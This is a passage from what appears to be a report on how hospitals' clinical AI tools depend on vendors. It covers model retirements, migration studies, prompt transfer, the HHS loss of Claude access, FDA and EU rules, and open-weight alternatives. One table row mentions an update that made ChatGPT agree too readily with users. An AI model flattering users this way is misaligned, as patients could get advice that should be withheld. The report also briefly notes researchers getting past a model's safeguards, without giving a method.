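Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reports that the shutdown of 23 October went ahead and included gpt-4-0613 (the June 2023 version of GPT-4), GPT-4 Turbo, and versions of o1 and o1-pro. Nobody can therefore use OpenAI's ordinary service to repeat the half of the comparisons by Chen's and Reese's teams that used gpt-4-0613.

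OpenAI gave less notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than it promises in its policy. It announced on 14 October 2026 that it would remove both models and their mini versions from the API three months later. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason and that the last weeks of the notice period fall over Christmas and New Year. OpenAI had already removed the models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but said that nothing changed in the API at that time (OpenAI, 2026). A model's removal from ChatGPT is therefore a poor guide to when a clinical tool will lose access to it.

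GPT-4.1 had the best format score in FireBench, which was published in March 2026. A clinic that chose the model for its score could use it for at most ten months. FireBench also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is no longer available, and GPT-5.1, which is available only until April. A published comparison can therefore become much less useful within about a year.

Google's plans can change quickly too. On 18 September 2026, Google wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". According to Releasebot, Google announced on 2 November that it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to other models from 1 December. In the same announcement, it warned of changes that can break a tool's code, including the removal of the temperature setting, so a tool may stop working even if its requests are rerouted.

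The same model can also have different retirement dates on different hosts. Anthropic's dates do not apply to Amazon's Bedrock or to the version of Claude that Google manages, since those companies set their own. Anthropic advises customers on any cloud platform to check the dates themselves instead of waiting for an email. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asks why one Google page lists the model's retirement date as 20 October 2026 and another lists it as having none.

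Anthropic publishes a date before which it will not retire each active model, usually about a year after release. For Claude Opus 5.5, that date is 22 September 2027. A hospital can count on the model until then, but Anthropic may announce the actual retirement date only 60 days ahead. In that time the hospital has to choose a replacement, revise the prompt, run the test again and get approval. A hospital that already has its test letters and reference outputs could probably manage this, but one that has to start by collecting letters might not.

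### How developers respond to a retirement

Kim searched GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, for commits (saved changes to code) with messages about leaving retired models. The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models or services that had already shut down.

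Two people independently read a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were real migrations. The others included commits that moved a project to the model in question rather than away from it, and updates to lists of models. Kim used the readers' labels to adjust the main results.

With the adjustment, an estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79 to 84%). The median commit came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the commits made after the shutdown, 9% came in the first week and 55% within three months.

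The 82% counts late migrations, not broken applications. The two readers classed 40% of the late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying of model lists. At that rate, about a third of all migrations were repairs after a shutdown. The true share of broken applications could be higher, because some messages leave out the fault. It could also be lower among applications that people were using.

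Migrations were late less often when vendors gave longer notice. Of the migrations away from Anthropic's models, which mostly had about two months' notice, 89% were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. In Kim's statistical model, each doubling of the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by just over 60%. The pattern is much less regular across individual retirements.

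| What the vendor retired | Notice in days | Late migrations | Commits that mention a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% | 44% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 79% | 17% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% | 35% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% | 21% |

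With about six months' notice, between 59% and 97% of migrations were still late. The one clear success was the retirement of the Assistants API, which came with a full year's notice. But the API was a way of building chatbots, not a model, so developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead. Across the 13 retirements in the analysis, the link between notice and lateness fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Longer notice probably helps, but these data don't show that six months is enough.

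A firm shutdown date may also matter. Google postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers moved away from it at a steady rate of 23 to 29 commits a week from February to July. In the first week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, by contrast, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week beforehand. Kim could not tell whether Google's model stopped gradually or whether fewer projects depended on it.

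### Failures that nobody sees

When a retired model returns an error, what the user sees depends on the tool's code. In about 8% of the real migrations, the code had hidden the error. Some applications returned an empty result or an apology that looked like the model's own answer. One, which identified dog breeds from photographs, answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project's developers discovered that its AI analysis had been broken in production for weeks.

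A referral tool could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer wrote the code to return "routine" whenever the model does not answer, so that staff never see a blank field. After the model is retired, the tool would mark every letter "routine", including letters about emergencies, and each would pass the schema check because "routine" is a valid urgency value. When the model does not answer, the code should send the letter to a person instead.

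Some developers had pinned a dated version to keep results reproducible and forgotten that it would expire. Both readers found this to be the direct cause in only 6 of 118 real migrations. Vendors email notices to the account that created the access key, and that account may belong to a contractor who has left. Several developers learned of the retirement from the error. OpenAI now includes the shutdown date in the model list that programs can request, so a tool can check it every day.

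### What a migration costs

In 94% of the migrations in Kim's study, developers had to edit the code because they had written the model's name there instead of in a settings file. In 26%, they had to edit at least three files. Most of these edits were small, but the amount of work depended on how the application used the model.

| Type of application | Projects' commits | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
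|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tool calls | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Document search | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

The figure of 693 lines for fine-tuned models comes from only 62 commits and may be too high. In the smaller set that people had checked, agents, document search and fine-tuned models all needed between 224 and 411 lines. Counting lines of code also leaves out the work that matters most in a clinic, which is finding out whether the new model makes different mistakes. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, and 8% mentioned a change to the prompt, so most developers seem to have changed only the model's name.

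Only 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to a different vendor, while 16% added a second vendor alongside the first. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave their vendor. Some projects already sent their requests through an abstraction layer, software that lets a developer change models in one place. The layer made the edits smaller than in other complex projects, but 70% of these migrations were still late. In 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although the later fixes came sooner.

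These results come from open-source projects, few if any of which are clinical tools. Hospitals have contracts, support staff and formal checks on changes, which could make them better prepared or slow them down. Kim's search also missed projects whose developers never named the retired model in a message, and projects that simply stopped working. The study is still the best evidence available of how developers respond when a model is retired.

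### Why prompts do not carry over cleanly

A developer never writes down every rule a tool needs. When the prompt doesn't cover a case, the model does what it learned to do in training, and the developer sees no problem as long as that behavior suits the tool. A new model may handle the same case differently.

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how model changes affected Tursio, their company's search tool for business databases. Tursio turns a question in ordinary English into a database query, making an average of 33 language model calls per question. The company built the tool on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and then had to replace the model twice within about a year. With the original prompts, the tool passed all of its own tests on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on a preview of GPT-4.5.

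Developers had adjusted the prompts until every test passed on the first model, which gave it an unfair advantage, so the failures are more informative than the scores. GPT-4.5 preview sometimes returned the wrong format or added a message such as "could not find", which broke the parser. GPT-4.1 followed the prompts more literally and inferred less. For instance, when a user asked how something had changed "over time", it left out the instruction to sort the results by date because the prompt did not require one.

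OpenAI had warned of this in its guide to GPT-4.1, which Tripathi and colleagues quote. According to the guide, the model follows explicit instructions more closely than earlier models but infers fewer unstated rules. Better instruction following can therefore break a prompt that relied on the old model to infer those rules.

One step turned part of a question into search filters. Its original prompt contained only three short instructions and some examples. Two of the instructions were to write column names with underscores and without quotation marks.

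The new prompt specified the exact layout of the answer and what to return when there were no filters, and it required the model to infer columns that the user had not named. With prompts like this, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests. The team had rewritten the prompts to pass those same tests, so the result does not show how the tool would handle new questions. They also built a separate set of 110 questions for future migrations, which they will need because OpenAI will withdraw GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

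The referral prompt has a gap of this kind because it doesn't specify what to put in the diagnoses field when the letter contains no diagnosis. One model might return an empty list, which the software can handle, but another might return "none stated", which the software would add to the patient's file as if it were a disease. The developer can prevent this with one more sentence in the prompt, but will probably think of it only after seeing the failure.

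Instructions added to correct an old model's faults can also cause trouble with a new one. If the developer added "always include a value for urgency" because the old model sometimes left the field blank, a more literal model may guess when it should ask for help. Studies disagree on how well prompts generally transfer to a new model. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), as Kim summarises it, found that accuracy falls substantially unless developers optimise the prompt again for the new model. The studies of logic and chess in the first section found small average losses or even gains. A clinic can take little reassurance from an average, because one new fault in the urgency field could outweigh many small improvements.

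Settings may not carry over either. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in the October 2026 version of its API, and a request that includes it now returns an error. A hospital that had set the temperature to 0 would have to delete the setting before the tool could run. In Kim's study, 7.5% of the commits mentioned such a change.

The replacement may also work differently. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. According to Digital Matters, Luna reasons before it answers by default, which can make replies slower and more expensive. Releasebot reports Google's warning that Gemini 4 Carbon may use more reasoning tokens than Gemini 4 Argon. A referral tool with a tight output limit could then receive records that are cut off partway through, even if the prompt and schema haven't changed.

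### When the base of a fine-tuned model goes

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's examples. A clinic might supply 500 old letters with correct records, so the model learns the clinic's format and how the clinic judges urgency. With a proprietary model, the vendor keeps the resulting weights, and the clinic can use them only through the vendor's service.

OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned version on the same day as the model it came from. A clinic that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will therefore lose its version on 14 January 2027. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Digital Matters concludes that customers will have no OpenAI model left to retrain on. Fine-tuning on the Gemini API ended in May 2025, when Google shut down the last model that supported it.

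The clinic keeps its 500 examples if it saved them elsewhere. It can put some of them into a new model's prompt, but it may find that nobody wrote down the rules they contain. Fine-tuning often lets a developer use a very short prompt, because the model has learned from the examples when to leave a field empty or how to handle a disease that the GP mentions only to rule it out. Someone now has to work out those rules from the letters and write them as instructions.

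A clinic can also lose its tests and prompts when a vendor shuts down the service that stores them. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its stored, reusable prompts and for normal use of its evaluation dashboard. A clinic that kept its regression tests in the dashboard had to move them to other software about six weeks before it needed them to check the replacement for GPT-4.1.

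## How could reliance on one vendor harm patients or halt a service?

A change at the vendor harms a patient only if it alters what the tool produces, nobody at the clinic notices in time, and the patient's care depends on the result. There is good evidence that model updates and retirements alter outputs. Much less is known about how they affect care, because the teams that measured these changes did not follow patients.

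| Change | What has happened | What could follow in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects the output | GPT-4 began putting code fences around programs after a 2023 update | Letters wait unread and care starts late |
| Urgency labels shift | A newer Claude 3.5 release got more emergency medicine questions wrong | Urgent patients join a slower queue |
| A content rule weakens | An update made ChatGPT agree too readily with users | A patient gets advice the tool should withhold |
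| The service stops | A US health department cut its staff off from Claude within days | Staff have to read every letter themselves again |

The middle column lists documented events, none of which is a documented injury. The right-hand column is plausible but so far is based mostly on reasoning.

### From a changed output to a patient

A rejected record does little harm if someone sees the error and reads the letter the same day. If the errors go to a log that nobody checks, a letter about a suspected cancer could wait for weeks.

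Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has a pilot in six states in which AI vendors help decide on prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it pays for a treatment. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), Medicare's agency sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. The reasons included late decisions, apparently wrong denials, and a portal that wasn't ready at launch. Vendors' faults can therefore delay decisions about care, although the account doesn't link these delays to a change of model.

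A shift in urgency labels is harder to notice because every record still passes the schema check. Suppose the referral clinic receives 200 letters a week and its tool correctly marks 40 of them urgent. A new model version marks only 30 of those 40, so ten urgent patients a week join the routine queue. If urgent patients wait two weeks and routine patients wait 20, each of the ten waits 18 weeks longer.

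Counting the urgent labels each week would not reveal the problem quickly. Even with an unchanged model, the weekly count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 (the square root of 200 × 0.2 × 0.8), so a single week with 30 urgent letters would look unremarkable. Over four weeks, the expected total would fall from 160 to 120, and this drop would stand out because the standard deviation is only about 11. By then, about 40 patients would be in the wrong queue.

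A more cautious model can cause delays too. If each week the new version marks 50 letters urgent and the clinic has 40 urgent appointments, the urgent queue grows by ten patients a week. After eight weeks, it holds 80 extra patients, and everyone in it, including the sickest, waits two weeks longer.

A tool's content rules also depend partly on the vendor. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a third-party model may influence when a device refuses a request, what content it allows and how it formats its output. A patient-facing tool that relies on the model to decline questions about doses could start answering them after a model update, or after the safety filter around the same model is loosened. A stricter filter might block the summary of a letter about an overdose.

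If the tool suddenly stops working, the main effect is extra work for staff. Suppose staff need five minutes to read and sort a letter by hand, but one minute to check the tool's record. For 200 letters a week, the tool saves about 13 hours. If the clinic has given those hours to other work, a backlog starts on the first day. Staff may also be out of practice. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, raises this concern about FDA reviewers, who could lose skill in judging evidence if they rely on AI to summarise it.

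Software failures have already disrupted care. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, and the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham cancelled non-urgent visits for the day. A vendor can also go out of business. Babylon, a British company with an AI symptom checker, collapsed in 2023 and closed its US service, while a buyer kept its British service running. A clinic that builds its work around one vendor's language model faces the same kinds of risk, although neither case involved a language model vendor.

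### How US health officials lost access to Claude

In March 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, cut its staff off from Claude for reasons unrelated to how well the model worked. This affected government employees' work rather than bedside care, but it shows that a large health organisation can lose a model that many people have learned to use.

HHS had given Claude to all its staff only in December 2025, under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year, FedScoop reported. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about the terms of use. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to rule out its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). On 27 February, President Trump ordered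 all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

AI leaders at HHS received notice of the shutdown less than an hour after Trump's post, according to The Hill's *Nobody really knows* (2026). NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes an email that staff received on Monday 2 March, telling them they could no longer log in. ChatGPT and Gemini remained available.

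Accounts differ on how much work the staff lost. An unnamed HHS leader told The Hill that thousands of employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, and that "everybody's work was lost". But FedScoop reported at the time that the first HHS email had promised to preserve users' history. When access returned in April, HHS staff learned that their earlier conversations and data were back too, according to TechRadar's *Orwellian Notion*. So most of the chats were probably unavailable for about five weeks rather than permanently lost. That would still disrupt any project with a deadline in March.

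HHS chose to move so fast. Trump's announcement also allowed a six-month phase-out, which NASA planned to use. According to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, HHS described its shutdown as temporary and told the technology heads of its divisions to find out which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them, but not to change anything yet. A hospital would be better off making such a list before it loses a model.

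The FDA seemed to have the most to lose. An anonymous FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was by far the most useful tool available for study reviews, regulatory writing and statistical code. The agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts. The employee said the decision, if confirmed, would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

This was one person's prediction on the day of the email, and later events only partly support it. The FDA had its own AI tool, Elsa, which still offered Claude that day and already included Gemini. According to a banner on an internal website, Gemini would become Elsa's main model. Athni reports that the FDA made the switch and released Elsa 4.0 on 6 May. The agency therefore had a working alternative from the start, and some of what reviewers had learned about writing prompts presumably carried over.

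However, a working alternative may not do the job as well. The same employee doubted that Gemini could analyse complex scientific reports in depth, and Athni does not compare the two models on the FDA's own tasks. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* suggested that losing Claude could hinder the agency's efforts to speed up drug reviews. Patients might then wait longer for new treatments. This is the most direct way the cut-off could affect them, but it remains only a possibility.

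Other agencies had very different experiences, as FedScoop and Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reported.

| Agency | Use of Claude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | They moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, "easily" according to a spokesman |
| State Department | An internal chatbot for summaries, drafts and translation | It switched to GPT-4.1 |
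| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot | The agency was reviewing its options within the six months |

Treasury's easy move is weak evidence that a hospital could do the same, because a clinical tool with a finely tuned prompt lacks the immediate checks available in coding and email. Engineers can run a program to see whether the new model's code works, and a person who drafts an email with a chatbot reads it before sending it. The State Department may have to move again, because OpenAI will withdraw GPT-4.1 from its own API in January 2027.

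### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government-wide ban. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) took effect after seven days. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that by 6 April federal workers were hearing that they could log in again. GSA, which handles much of the government's purchasing, also restored Anthropic's products.

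On 27 August, Lin ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that she found the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and failed to follow established procedures. The government won on a separation-of-powers claim and on claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim measures.

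The Pentagon had also made a separate designation under another rule. On 25 September, appeals judges at a different court, in Washington, then voted 2–1 to let it stand, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work.

Together, the rulings leave HHS free to use Claude but don't require it to, and the FDA's main tool has already moved to Gemini. Military hospitals belong to the Defense Department, so the September ruling could affect their clinical tools.

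Anthropic's service kept running throughout the dispute. A contract guaranteeing 99.9% availability would not have helped HHS, because the government itself had cut off access. Going to court restored access for civilian agencies, but their log-ins took about five weeks to return and the main ruling took six months.

### When a government restricts a model

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had unveiled only days earlier. Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models from all customers, Americans included. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 30 June, while Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations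 that the government had approved.

Few clinical tools could have depended on models that were a few days old. A clinic that waits some months before adopting a new release would probably have lost nothing, though waiting leaves less time to use the model before its retirement. The order matters more as a precedent for hospitals outside the United States, because a ban on foreign users would apply to nearly all their staff.

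Using two American vendors doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. On 26 June, before Fable 5 had returned, OpenAI announced that it would temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. Nobody lost a model they were already using because of this restriction, but a clinic planning to move from one vendor's newest model to the other's would have had to wait.

### The case for one vendor

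A hospital can still have good reasons to choose a single vendor. Each model needs its own tuned prompt, test on the clinic's letters and approval. If each vendor replaces its model twice a year, a hospital with two vendors has four migrations a year instead of two. Using two vendors also means that both receive patient data, so the security team has two services to check and a breach at either company could expose the letters.

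One contract is easier to manage, and one support team can look at the whole problem when something breaks. With two vendors and a layer of software between them, each company may blame another for a fault. A single large order can also earn a discount, but the $1 deal is poor evidence of that because several AI companies made the government similar offers, and none required an agency to use only one company.

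The biggest advantage of using one vendor may be accuracy. Suppose the best model makes a serious error on 2% of letters and the second-best on 4%. A clinic that sends all of its 10,000 letters a year to the best model gets 200 serious errors. If it sends half to each model, it gets 300. If the clinic receives 40 letters each working day, a three-day stop would delay about 120. Staff who can read those letters themselves might reasonably prefer an occasional stop to 100 more serious errors a year.

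The comparison changes if nobody has time to read the letters, if the stop lasts for weeks, or if the second model is just as accurate. It also applies only to routine use, since a second model kept in reserve causes no errors until someone turns it on. Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, said it expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because it did not depend on a single vendor for any part of its work. This is the company's own forecast, but a hospital with one vendor gives up that benefit.

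### Who is answerable when the model changes?

In the United States, the answer depends first on whether a tool is a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption to say that it does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A referral tool might qualify if staff read each letter before accepting the label. A tool that advises patients directly would not, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

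According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is clear that if a tool is a device, its manufacturer has to evaluate the finished product, even when another company supplies the model. Even if the model's vendor caused a change in the device's behaviour, the manufacturer has to show that the device is still safe and effective.

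Some changes to a device require a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for certain changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts, and a plan for the referral tool might fill them in like this:

- **Description of modifications:** replace the model with a newer version from the same vendor, while keeping the same five output fields.
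- **Modification protocol:** run 1,000 stored letters through the new version, compare its urgency labels with those of clinicians, and reject it if it places too many patients in a slower queue.
- **Impact assessment:** weigh the benefits of the new version against the risk of missed emergencies, and explain how the test and staff checks reduce that risk.

Whether the FDA would accept this plan is uncertain. If it did, the manufacturer could make the change without another submission, as long as the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA's guidance is not legally binding. It also explains which changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

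Such a plan works only if the manufacturer can test the new version before patients' letters reach it. When Google rerouted requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model, a manufacturer using Gemini 3.7 Flash would have had no chance to follow its protocol first. Such a manufacturer would need a host that keeps the model version fixed, or software that stops the tool when the service returns an unexpected model name.

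In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, but it has not settled how to regulate changes to them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options for handling changes, including updates by a third-party model developer. They range from having the manufacturer only document the change in its own quality system to requiring it to get the FDA's permission before making the change. The FDA also asked how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to updates.

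Another proposal would let model developers give the FDA confidential information about their models, which device manufacturers could then cite in their applications. This might help a small company that can't get such details from its vendor. But filing would be voluntary, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a filing would not authorise the model for any medical use or relieve the manufacturer of its duty to prove safety. A file about one version would also contain little information about the next. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

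European law makes a similar distinction. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". The definition excludes changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment. A provider could therefore plan for a model replacement, but an unexpected change by the vendor that affected the system's compliance could count as substantial. The EU's rules for medical devices also require some manufacturers to get approval for changes that could affect safety or performance.

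American hospitals are about to lose one source of information about predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers such a tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, including how the developer validated the tool and would maintain and monitor it. On 26 October 2026, HHS finalised the HTI-5 rule, which removes this requirement from 28 December, along with the developer's duty to apply risk management to these tools.

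According to Nonalgorithmic, the government argued that clinicians rarely opened this information during care and that compliance discouraged investment. It also left the safety of algorithms to the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some pointed out that the information's main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not clinicians treating patients. The information is most useful to these staff when a model changes, because they can compare the old and new validation results. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their contracts and to ask for them again with every model update.

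In a 2026 brief, the American Medical Association (AMA) assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that use clinical AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its argument is that doctors who have little control over a tool's design and use should not have to be the ones who protect patients from its errors. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in limiting their liability, and its brief does not bind courts.

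The argument applies well to a silent model change. A rheumatologist who sees a letter marked "routine" cannot tell that the vendor replaced the model on Tuesday. The vendor knows the date but doesn't have the clinic's test letters, so only the clinic can rerun them, and it may not know that it needs to. A contract can solve this by requiring the vendor to give notice of every change, including changes to filters, and by naming the person at the hospital who must receive the notice and can switch the tool off.

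## Can open-weight models or a second vendor remove the dependence?

Open-weight models and a second vendor each remove part of the dependence. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model no longer needs a vendor to keep that model available, but it becomes responsible for the hardware and upkeep. A second vendor can shorten an interruption if the hospital has already tested the second vendor's model with a prompt that suits that model.

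A hospital that downloads an open-weight model has its own copy, which the developer can't withdraw, update or replace with a newer model. The hospital can keep running the version it tested for as long as it has working hardware and keeps to the licence. If the model runs on the hospital's own computers, patients' letters stay within the hospital.

Some old versions of open-weight models stay in use. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests to hosted open-weight models in the last three months of 2025 and found that Qwen2.5-72B still had users after newer Qwen models came out. They suggest that customers keep a version that has passed their own tests, but their data can't confirm the reason.

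A downloaded model gives no protection against an order to stop using it. HHS lost Claude because the US government instructed its agencies to stop using it, and the government could give the same instruction about an open-weight model.

### What a hospital can run

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run a language model have to hold its weights in memory. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 27 billion weights needs about 54 GB. Compressing the weights to 4 bits cuts this to a quarter, but it can change the outputs, so the hospital has to test the compressed version. The table shows the memory needed for the weights alone, and the letter and the reply take up some more.

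| Model | Weights (billions) | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Mistral Small | 24 | 48 GB | 12 GB |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 | 54 GB | 14 GB |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 | 240 GB | 60 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 | 3,200 GB | 800 GB |

Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the server still has to store all the weights.

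Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland had 72 GB of GPU memory for the tests in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came second in LIFT-Bench, would need eleven times as much even at 4 bits per weight. The hospital's three GPUs were also too old for the 16-bit format that some models use, so the software expanded those models' weights to 32 bits. At 32 bits, a model with 24 billion weights needs 96 GB, so the software had to move the part that didn't fit on the GPUs to the server's slower main memory.

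A few hospitals have far more computing power. Mayo Clinic has a Blackwell SuperPOD, a large cluster of Nvidia's GPUs, and expects it to cut some work on pathology slides from four weeks to one, according to *Inside Mayo Clinic’s new AI engine* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The Lausanne team tested six open-weight models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on tasks based on the hospital's French-language records. The team included no worked examples in the prompts and did not train the models further.

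| Task | Best score among the six models (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Finding a planted fact in a long letter | 0.998 |
| Finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 0.35 |
| Finding names, dates and other identifying details | 0.34 |
| Summarising a discharge letter | 0.17 |

The planted fact was split between two sentences far apart in the letter, one saying that a dinosaur was called Jackson and the other that Jackson was purple. The model had to give the dinosaur's colour. The first three scores are F1, and the last measures overlap with a reference summary, so it isn't comparable with the others. For identifying details, RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on labelled examples of the task, scored 0.94. Clinicians who rated the models' diagnostic suggestions and notes for patients were generally dissatisfied or neutral.

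Copying an age from a referral letter resembles the dinosaur test, but finding every diagnosis is closer to finding side effects, so the Lausanne study is a reason to test a local model on each task separately. The study is weak evidence about what a 2026 model of similar size can do, because all six of its models date from early 2025 or before, and newer models of that size, such as Qwen3.6 27B, follow instructions better.

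Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, tested newer models on 1,200 radiology reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. The models had to recognise findings that a report mentions only to exclude, as in "no evidence of dissection". The referral tool must do the same when a GP names a disease to rule it out.

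With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 Chat had an F1 score of 0.974, compared with 0.957 for the open-weight Gemma 4 31B and 0.950 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, which the team used through a hosted service. A radiologist had refined the prompt on GPT-5.3 Chat, which may have given that model an advantage. In a small trial, the team added brief notes to the prompt about each of the other models' common errors. Qwen's score rose from 0.836 to 0.858, while Gemma's fell from 0.878 to 0.858.

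The best scores, 0.982 to 0.985, came from BERT and two related models, which can label text but not write it, trained on 4,200 expert-labelled reports. One of them, ALBERT, processed the 1,200 test reports for about one cent in rented computing, compared with $21.80 for GPT-5.3 Chat. Most of the cost was expert labelling, which Weng and colleagues estimate at 63 to 126 hours. When GPT-5.3 Chat supplied the labels instead, ALBERT's score fell only from 0.977 to 0.972.

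If the vendor's terms allow it, a clinic could use a proprietary model in this way to train a small model that it keeps after the vendor retires the proprietary one. The small model would do only one job. For example, it could flag excluded diagnoses but not write the referral summary.

### Ageing and upkeep

A frozen model isn't updated with new drugs or guidelines, which matters little for copying a patient's age but could matter for judging urgency. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that a general language model, unlike a sepsis predictor trained on one population, doesn't inevitably get worse as patients change. Its knowledge can still go out of date, and the prompts and working practices around it can change.

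The hospital also has to replace broken hardware, install security updates for the software that runs the model, and repeat its tests after each update. If it has only one server, a single fault stops the tool, and there is no vendor to fix it.

Hospitals tend to underestimate such work. Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer said the costs of maintaining clinical AI were "far higher" than expected, as Diaz (2026) reported in *Mayo AI chief*. The remark covers clinical AI in general, so it doesn't show that open-weight models cost more than proprietary ones. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic’s more than 500 AI models*, Mayo added more AI-specific oversight as the work grew, and in 2025 it appointed a chief AI implementation officer. Few clinics could do the same. One health system leader quoted by Digital Health Insights said the business case had never included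 the costs of training physicians and setting up governance for new tools.

Saving money is a weak reason for a small clinic to run its own model, and privacy and control over the model version are better ones. GPT-5.3 Chat cost about 1.8 cents per radiology report. At that rate, a clinic with 10,000 referral letters a year would pay about $180, far less than the cost of a GPU server and someone to maintain it. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues consider total cost of ownership as important as accuracy when choosing between the two options (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, 2025).

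### The same weights on different hosts

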